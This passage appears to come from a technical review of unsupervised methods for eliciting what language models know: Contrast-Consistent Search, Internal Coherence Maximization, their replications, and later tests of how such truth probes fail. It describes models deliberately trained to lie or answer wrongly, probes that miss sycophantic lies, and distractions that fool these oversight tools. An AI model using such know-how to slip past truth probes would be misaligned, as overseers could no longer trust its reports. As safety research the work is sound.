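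**Random words.** With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all did well at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct sentiment labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained their sentiment.

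Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability, which the loss penalises heavily. The probe must instead respond to a combination of the random word and the proposed answer. Let $w$ be $+1$ for Banana and $-1$ for Shed, and let $e$ be $+1$ if the proposed answer is "positive" and $-1$ if it is "negative". The product $w \times e$ has opposite signs for the two texts in a pair, as the loss requires. Normalisation doesn't remove this product by subtracting the mean, because the mean is already zero. Among the "positive" texts, for example, $e$ is always $+1$ and $w$ is $+1$ half the time.

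Truth is also a product in this task. If $s$ is $+1$ for a favorable review and $-1$ for an unfavorable one, the completed text is true when $s \times e$ is $+1$. CCS requires the model to represent $s \times e$ in a way a linear probe can read, and the distraction works if the model also represents $w \times e$.

Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that models quite generally represent combinations like this one, even though they are useless. Marks (2024) thought the idea absurd and ran experiments to disprove it, but concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that Shah was right. The effect may be weaker in some models. A commenter on Marks's post tried another model and could read two separate features with over 90% accuracy, but their combination with at most 75%.

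**A stated opinion.** Random words like these are unlikely in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of her view with Chinchilla and T5, but only after several with T5-FLAN-XXL.

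The probe had learned a shortcut, but it isn't clear which one. It may have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation that fits equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, and the probe may just detect whether the two words match.

The next experiment used prompts that implied Alice's opinion without stating her answer, to avoid this kind of word matching. The task was to pick the topic of a short text from two choices. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on all other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect.

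Another objection to this experiment is that a probe giving Alice's answer could be tracking the literal truth of the text, even though it gets the topic wrong. The completed text reads "Alice says", followed by one of the choices, and the prompt has explained that Alice won't say "company". So if the topic is a company, it is arguably true that Alice says something else.

**Prompt wording.** The fourth experiment, which had no planted feature, compared a plain prompt with two longer ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One longer prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. The other gave the same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. Both improved accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means, while the other two models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions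 shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. Even if the instructions make truth easier to find by changing what the model computes, someone still has to choose the prompt, and without gold labels there is no way to tell which one works best.

Finally, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. In every case, the actual agreement was higher than this kind of calculation predicted. This alone is weak evidence that the two methods are similar, since any two reasonable methods might fail on the same hard questions. The original results are stronger evidence, with PCA averaging 70.1% in the tests where CCS averaged 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that most of CCS's accuracy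 seems to come from the contrast pairs, and very little from its special loss.

Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring consistency, but some algebra suggests otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of $\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x^-)$ along some direction. Normalisation has given both an average of zero, so

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab]$$

PCA finds the direction that maximizes this. The first two terms are large when both positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors much the same directions as the CCS loss, and both methods can pick out the same salient feature instead of truth.

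### Telling "true" from "false"

Even a probe that separates true statements from false ones perfectly does not show which group is the true one, because swapping the two leaves the corrected loss unchanged. The argument is the same as in the second theorem. Burns and colleagues computed the test-set accuracy with each group labelled true and reported the higher figure. This uses gold labels, but only to choose once between the two labellings.

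The swap also means that 50% is the wrong baseline, because no probe can score below it. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested probes with random weights and found an average accuracy of 75% on some of the easier datasets. The swap explains only a little of this, since coin tosses on 400 test questions would average about 52% after choosing the better labeling. On those datasets, even random directions contain a good deal of information about the answer. One of the creators of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. That is fair, but the gain over an untrained probe is smaller than a comparison with 50% implies.

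In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest a way to work out which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the "false" side. This works only if the model can evaluate such combinations and the probe tracks truth.

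In practice, a few questions with known answers would usually be enough to choose the direction. But the right choice for those questions may be wrong for others. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, Farquhar and colleagues chose the direction using only questions about other topics. Almost half of the CCS probes passed that check and then gave the wrong answers about companies.

### Whether there are only a few features like truth

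Burns replies to the theorems that most of the $2^{1000}$ rules are arbitrary, and that there is no reason to expect a model to represent them. He expects an advanced model to represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what the model itself treats as true and what a human would say. Researchers could then list the candidates and pick the right one with a little extra information. For instance, the "what a human would say" feature should be close to 50/50 on questions that no human can answer.

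Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, the accuracy had fallen only slightly. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing among them could be hard. One of the creators of CCS replied that the 20 probes might all sort the questions in nearly the same way. The accuracies support this for at least the first two probes on UnifiedQA, which were right 92% and 91% of the time. They can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they must agree on at least 83% of the questions, even though their directions are at right angles.

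A more serious objection is that a language model may also represent the beliefs of simulated characters. It learns to predict text by all sorts of people, so knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe would help it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that many such sets of beliefs could each satisfy the consistency rules. For example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat also thinks that "the Earth is not flat" is false. Adding more logical rules, such as the one for "and", would exclude Banana and Shed but not a character with coherent beliefs.

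They expect this problem to affect future methods too, but their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for shortcuts in general. In the stated-opinion experiment, the probe could be matching words, and the implied-opinion result depends on how one reads "Alice says". They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found in 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee finding truth. This supports the general point about shortcuts but doesn't show that a probe has found a character's beliefs. Burns's claim that there are few candidates is also a prediction about future models, and the original experiments didn't test it.

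### Repairs and later tests

Some problems with CCS have more practical causes. Roger found that the original loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss from answering 0.4 every time. The probe had overfitted to peculiarities of its training questions. It was often still accurate, because when its two probabilities conflicted, it tended to be more confident in the right one. On GPT-J, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer sometimes lowered accuracy, but much less so when the probe used activations from eight layers earlier.

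Normalisation can also remove information about truth. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 90% of the questions. Then 90% of the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their average also subtracts most of what they have in common as true statements. If truth is $+1$ and falsehood $-1$ along some direction, the average is 0.8. The true texts end up at 0.2 and the false ones at $-1.8$, and the variance along that direction is 0.36, compared with 1 in a balanced dataset. If every answer were yes, the variance would be zero. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that all the original experiments used balanced datasets, and reports that imbalance harms CCS and similar methods. Balancing a dataset this way requires knowing the answers, so the original experiments relied on gold labels here too.

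Cluster normalisation, a technique from 2024, tries to remove distractions like Banana and Shed. It sorts the question pairs into clusters by their activations, then subtracts averages within each cluster. In a cluster where every prompt ends in "Banana", the product $w \times e$ is the same for all the "positive" texts, so the subtraction removes it. But if the clusters separated favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, the same step would remove $s \times e$, which is the truth. The technique therefore works only if the distraction is what separates the clusters. It also offers no obvious way to tell a model's knowledge from a character's beliefs.

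Unsupervised probes have had better results on "quirky" models, which researchers deliberately train to give wrong answers in certain contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that probes on the middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalised well from easy examples to hard ones, and from contexts where the model answered truthfully to contexts where it did not. The probes could therefore still read the correct answer from the activations when the output was wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped to show with their absurd prefixes. However, the probes had the advantage of training on truthful examples, which someone has to identify.

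## Letting a model label a dataset so that the labels fit together

Answers chosen by coin toss can satisfy Contrast-Consistent Search because its loss scores each question separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, compares answers across questions. A pretrained model labels a whole dataset, and a search program looks for the set of labels that the model can most easily predict from one another.

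Labels like these are pseudo-labels, meaning answers that a model produces and developers then treat as correct. Developers can put them in a prompt as solved examples (few-shot prompting) or use them as a fairly small dataset for training the model further (fine-tuning).

### The score

ICM turns every task into claims to mark "True" or "False". In GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, each claim is a worked solution. In Alpaca, which pairs each user request with two responses, a claim might be that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B.

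The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labeled dataset, $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $\theta$ is the model. The program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is zero if the model gives every hidden label a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict.

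Unlike CCS, ICM can distinguish "true" from "false", because its labels are English words whose meanings the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Labeling these claims "True" and their reverses "False" scores higher than the opposite labeling, because it fits the meaning of "harmless" that the model has already learned.

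Mutual predictability has an easy constant solution. A model that has just read a hundred claims marked "True" will expect the next label to be "True" as well. ICM therefore subtracts a count of logical conflicts:

$$I(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

The function $c$ is 1 if two labels conflict and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to predictability. In mathematics, two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. In comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The mathematics rule still allows a labeling that marks every solution false, since that labeling contains no conflicts.

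### Four questions with two answers each

Suppose a model labels answers to four questions as true or false. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and giving both the same label counts as a conflict. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label the eight answers, and 16 of them have no conflicts. One of the 16 is correct. Another marks the longer answer to each question as true, which is wrong half the time if length has nothing to do with correctness.

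The probabilities in this table are invented. The sum for $I$ counts each conflict twice, once in each order, so marking everything true gives eight conflicts.

| Labeling | Probability of each label | $P$ | $I$ | $U$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $U$ at $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true | 0.98 | −0.16 | 8 | −8.2 | −16.1 |
| Correct answers true | 0.80 | −1.79 | 0 | −1.8 | −89.3 |
| Longer answers true | 0.95 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.4 | −20.5 |
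| Coin toss for each question | 0.50 | −5.55 | 0 | −5.5 | −277.3 |

The coin toss scores badly, which is an improvement on CCS. With $\alpha = 1$, the conflict count also rules out the constant solution. But the shortcut scores highest, because length is easier to learn from seven labeled answers than correctness is. Neither the shortcut nor the correct labeling has any conflicts, so changing $\alpha$ scales both scores by the same factor and can't change which is higher.

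A large $\alpha$ also favors the constant solution. Marking everything true scores higher than the correct labels when $\alpha$ is above about 4.9, and higher than the length rule when it is above about 32. Adding questions would not change these thresholds, because both parts of the score grow in proportion. Wen and colleagues always start with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20.

Correctness may well be easier for a real model to predict than length, in which case ICM would favor the correct labels, but the score doesn't guarantee this.

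### The search and its repair step

A dataset of 2,560 claims has $2^{2560}$ labelings, far too many to try. ICM instead builds up a labeled set step by step:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, giving preference to those with a logical connection to claims already in the set.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the set.
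4. If this creates a conflict, try every consistent way of labeling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the result if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls from 10 as the search goes on.

The search can return to claims it has already labeled, which lets it correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started it with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately.

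The last step tends to accept easy claims first. Adding a label usually lowers $U$, because every logarithm is zero or negative. By step 100, $T$ is about 1.8. If $\alpha = 50$ and the other labels' probabilities don't change, a new label with probability 0.98 then has a 57% chance of being kept, and one with probability 0.80 has a 0.2% chance.

Wen and colleagues added the repair step because maximizing $U$ alone still left many conflicts. In their published pseudocode, a repair takes effect only if it raises $U$. Removing one conflict adds 2 points, but at $\alpha = 50$ a drop of 0.04 in $P$ cancels that gain. Even so, the consistency part mattered a great deal on Alpaca, where the search without it nearly always ended with the same label on every example. On TruthfulQA, leaving it out rarely had this effect and made the results only moderately worse.

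For datasets too large to fit in a prompt, a second version divides the claims into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, and relabels the group left out. Logically connected claims stay in the same group, so the model can't infer a claim's label just from having seen the opposite claim in training.

### What Wen and colleagues found

The main experiments used two open models from the 2024 Llama 3.1 family, one with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy after training on labels from different sources, except for CCS, which trains only a probe.

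| Task | Gold or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. Each human label in Alpaca's training set came from one person, while the test used the majority judgment of four people, so ICM agreed with the majority better than training on individual judgments did. ICM also produced the 80% accuracy at picking out the man's blog post, compared with 60% for people.

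In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers usually train an assistant using a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score responses. Wen and colleagues trained the reward model on ICM labels instead. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version with smaller models, the label-free assistant won 60% of direct comparisons.

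Results for the reward models were more mixed. With 5,000 training examples, ICM labels worked slightly better than human labels for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. That model evidently learned something from the human labels that ICM had not elicited. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free training to do better than training on human labels once models are broadly better than people at the tasks.

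Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and the gold label always favored that one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. This failure is fairly harmless because the labels had no relation to the sun. A rival concept that is easier for the model to predict, like length in the four-question case, would do more damage. Canavan and colleagues came closer to that situation with PolitiFact comments, where political leaning displaced factual accuracy, although they tested a related method that takes less compute than ICM.

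### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use only some parts of ICM, on the same datasets, to find out which parts matter. They measured how much of the gap between no examples and gold labels each method closes. On GSM8K, for instance, the model scored at most about 68% with gold examples. It scored about 61% with four randomly labeled examples, about ten points more than with no examples. Random labels closed about 59% of the gap, or 10 of the 17 points.

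Across the datasets in their main comparison, random labels closed 53–93% of the gap in few-shot prompting. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what the task looks like and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example scored within one point of prompting with gold examples. Some of the gap was also an unintended effect of formatting. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, which in Llama's training text usually comes before a number, so the model mostly predicted a number instead of "True" or "False".

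Two additions closed most of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the model labels some claims, and its labels become the examples for labeling the next batch. The other addition enforces consistency between batches. Suppose a model gives the claim "A is better than B" a probability of 0.9 and the reverse a probability of 0.7. If each claim is labeled separately, both are marked true, so one label must be wrong. If only the more likely claim can be marked true, both labels are right as long as the model ranks the two claims correctly, even if it has a general tendency to say "True".

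Together, bootstrapping and consistency closed 83–100% of the gap in few-shot prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. Neither optimises mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it because the model bases each new label on earlier ones. Restricting the examples to the model's most confident labels added little, so labelling easy claims first, as ICM does, may not matter much either.

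The blog-post result looks less impressive in this light. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples and about 78% with gold examples. Wen and colleagues had reported roughly 65% with no examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the numbers differ. If their numbers are right, the model was already much better than people at this task, and ICM had very little left to elicit.

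All these comparisons used around 2,000 training examples. With around 30,000, which GSM8K and Alpaca both allow, accuracy after fine-tuning on gold labels rose by about ten points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance, instead of regenerating them during training, prevented the collapse, but consistent random-label prompting and bootstrapping still did not benefit from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to larger training runs teaching a model new things, whereas label-free methods mostly draw out what it has already learned. Matching gold labels on 2,000 examples may therefore be an easy test. They did not test ICM at the larger size.

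### Gold labels inside the TruthfulQA rule

Wen, Ankner and colleagues write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's website, that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA forbids marking two different answers to the same question as correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments instead required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their gold labels were the same, and opposite labels if they were opposite.

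This rule reveals a lot about the correct labels. Six answers to one question have 64 possible labelings, but only two satisfy the rule, and one of those is entirely correct. If the model labels one answer correctly, the rule determines the correct labels for the other five. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg have the same gold label, so the rule requires all four to be true or all four to be false. They contradict each other, which suggests that all four are false, and a model that knows Rome is a capital can reject the other three without knowing anything about them.

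Wen and colleagues initially doubted their results, so they reran the algorithm on a file with the labels removed. That check would not catch information hidden in how the answers are grouped. Nobody has measured how much the rule contributed to the 90.9% on TruthfulQA, but that figure is weaker evidence than the GSM8K result, where the rule needs only the final answers stated in the solutions.

### Attempts to repeat it, and later uses

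Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the official ICM code, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the blog posts, they reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Finding the peak in order to stop there would have required gold labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar trouble. mychiffonn's *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small reimplementation without the repair step, got 56–60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples, though it also used different models.

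One of Wen's co-authors reproduced the findings independently with separate code and a different model. Further checks are difficult because the method needs so much computation. Every new label requires the model to reassess all the existing ones, so labeling 256 claims takes at least $256^2/2 \approx 33{,}000$ runs of the model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

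*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four open models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgments by crowdworkers, every model reached at least 81% accuracy. On ETHICS, which covers several moral theories, ICM raised Llama 8B from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. The gold labels in both datasets are people's opinions, so these figures show that the models can reproduce common moral views, but not that those views are right.

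Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They used statements that some group has, or should have, a particular human right, and measured how consistently the labels affirmed them. The error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with 11.97% for pretrained models and 9.85% for chat models. But if an error means failing to affirm a right, marking every statement true would give an error rate of zero. Mutual predictability is prone to this constant solution, in which every example gets the same label, so the lower rate may not reflect better moral judgment.

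In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng (also one of Wen's co-authors) used ICM to infer the views of particular groups of people. They put the labels into prompts as examples and tested whether the model could then predict the group's other views. ICM labels did about as well as gold labels on surveys from 13 countries (71.7% against 71.2%), surveys of American political groups (81.9% against 81.0%), and preferences between styles of response (78.7% against 79.2%). With OLMo-3-7B, the smallest of six models, ICM labels gave worse results than no examples on three of four datasets.

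These results bear on whether a model contains only a few truth-like features, as Burns expected, or the beliefs of many characters, as Farquhar and colleagues expected. The same procedure can evidently recover the opinions of Democrats or Republicans, depending on which group the prompt names. Opinions differ from factual beliefs, but this suggests that a model can support many coherent labelings, and that the task has to be worded to pick out the right one.

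### Whether coherence itself helps

Two experiments suggest that coherent labels have some value beyond their accuracy. Wen and colleagues made labels exactly as accurate as ICM's but with random mistakes, and these worked substantially worse as examples. Mahbub and colleagues found the same on all four of their datasets, with a difference of about eight points on the two sets of surveys. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which coherence protects against overfitting.

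A simpler explanation may be that random mistakes sometimes fall on obvious claims, which makes the task confusing, while ICM's mistakes probably fall on claims the model finds difficult anyway. If so, the experiments show that coherent labels are easier for the model to learn from. This could make a coherent set of wrong labels more harmful than a scattered one, but neither experiment tested that.

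There is some direct evidence that the most coherent labels aren't always the most accurate. ICM did poorly for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, so Mahbub and colleagues reran the search with four human answers fixed for each country, on the questions where the model was least certain. The coherence score fell, but accuracy on new questions, measured against what people in each country had said, rose for all three countries, by more than thirty points for Nigeria.

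## Tests where truth is not the most prominent feature

The datasets on which label-free methods nearly matched gold labels were unusually convenient. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were idealised, with about as many true examples as false ones, no common feature more salient than the truth, and a definite answer to every question. For someone checking AI systems for rare rule-breaking, by contrast, nearly all the examples would be harmless, some would be debatable, and the most noticeable difference between two of them might be their length.

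Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tested various methods on them. Some methods only prompt the model, using no examples, randomly labeled examples or bootstrapped labels. Others use probes, including CCS, PCA and probes with random weights. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on gold labels for an easy task in the hope that the result carries over to a hard one. Their easy task was judging which of two numbers is larger.

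The label-free probes had some help from gold labels, which Canavan and colleagues used to make two choices that a developer without labels could not make. They read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K math problems. They also tried calling each side of each probe "true" and kept the better choice.

### Distractions in math problems

For the salience test, each GSM8K problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the correct one. Canavan and colleagues gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and periods. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense instead of the present.

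The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the change of tense.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so the damage is their only evidence that the opinion is more salient. A professor's answer to a school math problem is also normally good evidence, unlike exclamation marks, so the model may have been treating the professor as a reliable source. That would usually be sensible, but in this dataset the professor was right only half the time.

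Cluster normalisation, which was meant to remove distractions like "Banana" and "Shed", did not appreciably help CCS or PCA here.

### Asking for one feature and getting another

The PolitiFact comments already contained a competing feature, political leaning, and only ensembles of PCA probes avoided it when the prompt asked about factual correctness. When Canavan and colleagues instead asked whether a comment was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness. For most methods, then, changing the question in the prompt had little effect on which feature they found.

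Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this test, may lack the information to classify politicians' claims as true or false. That would explain low accuracy on the factual question, but it would not by itself make the labels correlate with politics.

The second dataset consisted of comments from news sites, which people had rated for toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt again had little influence on the result. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched the toxicity ratings about as well as they matched the explicitness ratings, or better.

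### Training sets where almost everything is true

The normalisation step in CCS and PCA can remove the truth when most of the training claims have the same label. If a share $q$ of the claims are correct, the variance left along the truth direction, relative to a balanced dataset, is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This is only about 0.04 when 99% of the claims are correct. The formula is symmetric, so a training set of only incorrect claims should be as bad as one of only correct claims.

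With only correct solutions in the training set, CCS and PCA became much worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are, while correct ones are more alike, so some useful variation survives the subtraction. The experiment doesn't test this. A developer without labels would not know which kind of training set they had.

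Most methods did poorly on the more realistic task of telling malicious computer scripts from safe ones when they were trained on mostly or only safe scripts.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that is trained only on safe examples and flags inputs that look unlike them. It could catch kinds of harm that nobody has labeled. But it can also flag harmless inputs that differ from the training set, and an operator who makes it less sensitive to avoid these false alarms will miss more harmful inputs.

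### Questions with no right answer

A method should also be unsure about claims that have no correct answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. Each method gives every claim a truth score, and the political claims should get scores in the middle.

They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. If $G$ stands for the scores on math, $P$ for the scores on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages, it is

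$$R = \frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the total variance when math and politics each make up half of the mixture, so $R$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences among the math scores. Some invented scores show how it behaves:

| Scores on math | Scores on politics | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
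| Half at +1, half at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | Half at +1, half at −1 | 50% |
| Close to +1 (variance 0.04) | Close to −1 (variance 0.04) | 2% |

A method could reach 100% while getting all the math wrong, so Canavan and colleagues also report the AUROC on math. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

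Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two subjects had equal average scores, a method at exactly 60% would still have political scores spread 82% as widely as its math scores.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's website. Some techniques learned to tell math from politics, as in the last row of the table. Others treated political opinions as factual questions, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

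The confidence term in the CCS loss contributes to the problem by pushing the probe towards a definite answer even where there isn't one. The designers want a probe that, for example, gives the two texts in each math pair probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and both texts in each political pair 0.5. But that probe's average loss is about fifty times the loss of one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 for both subjects.

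A supervised probe did much better, but its training labels included a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so they already identified which questions had no answer.

### Ensembles and labeled easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for fixing these problems. One was that truth might be among the few hundred most salient features even if it was not the first, so they combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes. The probes were either random or the leading directions from PCA.

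The simplest way of combining the probes used no labels. It added probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on most of the training examples. This stops probes from cancelling each other out just because they point in opposite directions. It also means that if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

The other hope was to use an easy task to exclude irrelevant features. A probe for political leaning, for instance, should be useless for comparing numbers. One version added the CCS loss on the hard task to an ordinary supervised loss on the easy one. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble by

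$$w_i \propto e^{(A_i - 0.5)/0.1}$$

where $A_i$ is the probe's AUROC on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. That sounds decisive, but if one probe out of 256 scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the good one would have only about 18% of the total weight.

These methods sometimes helped, but no version did well on all three challenges. The PCA ensembles avoided the political shortcut on the PolitiFact comments but not the toxicity shortcut on the news-site comments. Rescaling the probes, so that those with the widest range of scores would not dominate, made the ensembles worse at ignoring the professor.

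An imbalance in the hard dataset can't affect easy-to-hard generalisation used on its own, because the probe never trains on that dataset. But the method works only if the model represents truth in much the same way in both tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found cases where this fails. They trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On similar statements about five cities, its AUROC was 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did contain the information, but the probe trained on the easier task had learned the wrong direction. Poulis and colleagues think that with two cities, the model checks each one separately without really counting.

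Probes can still transfer between tasks. In the same model, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. This failure is a problem because the most damaging distraction in the math test was a sycophancy cue, the professor's opinion.

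People know the answers to easy tasks, so on those tasks "true" and "what a person would say" have the same labels, and the labels can't show which of the two a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated a closely related ambiguity with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model is answering an ally, the true bit and the answer the rules require are always the same.

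Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. A probe could therefore still recover the truth, but this took true labels for cases where the model was lying, the labels a developer is least likely to have. The game is also simple. The bit is written in the prompt, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it.

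Labels can be hard to obtain even for easy tasks. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) does without them by having a model write easier versions of a math problem, keep the ones it answers consistently, and use its worked solutions as guidance for the original. This improved results for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but a stronger model judged about one in five of the easier problems to be badly posed or wrongly answered, so some errors that the model's answers shared passed the consistency check.

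### Fine-tuning and larger models

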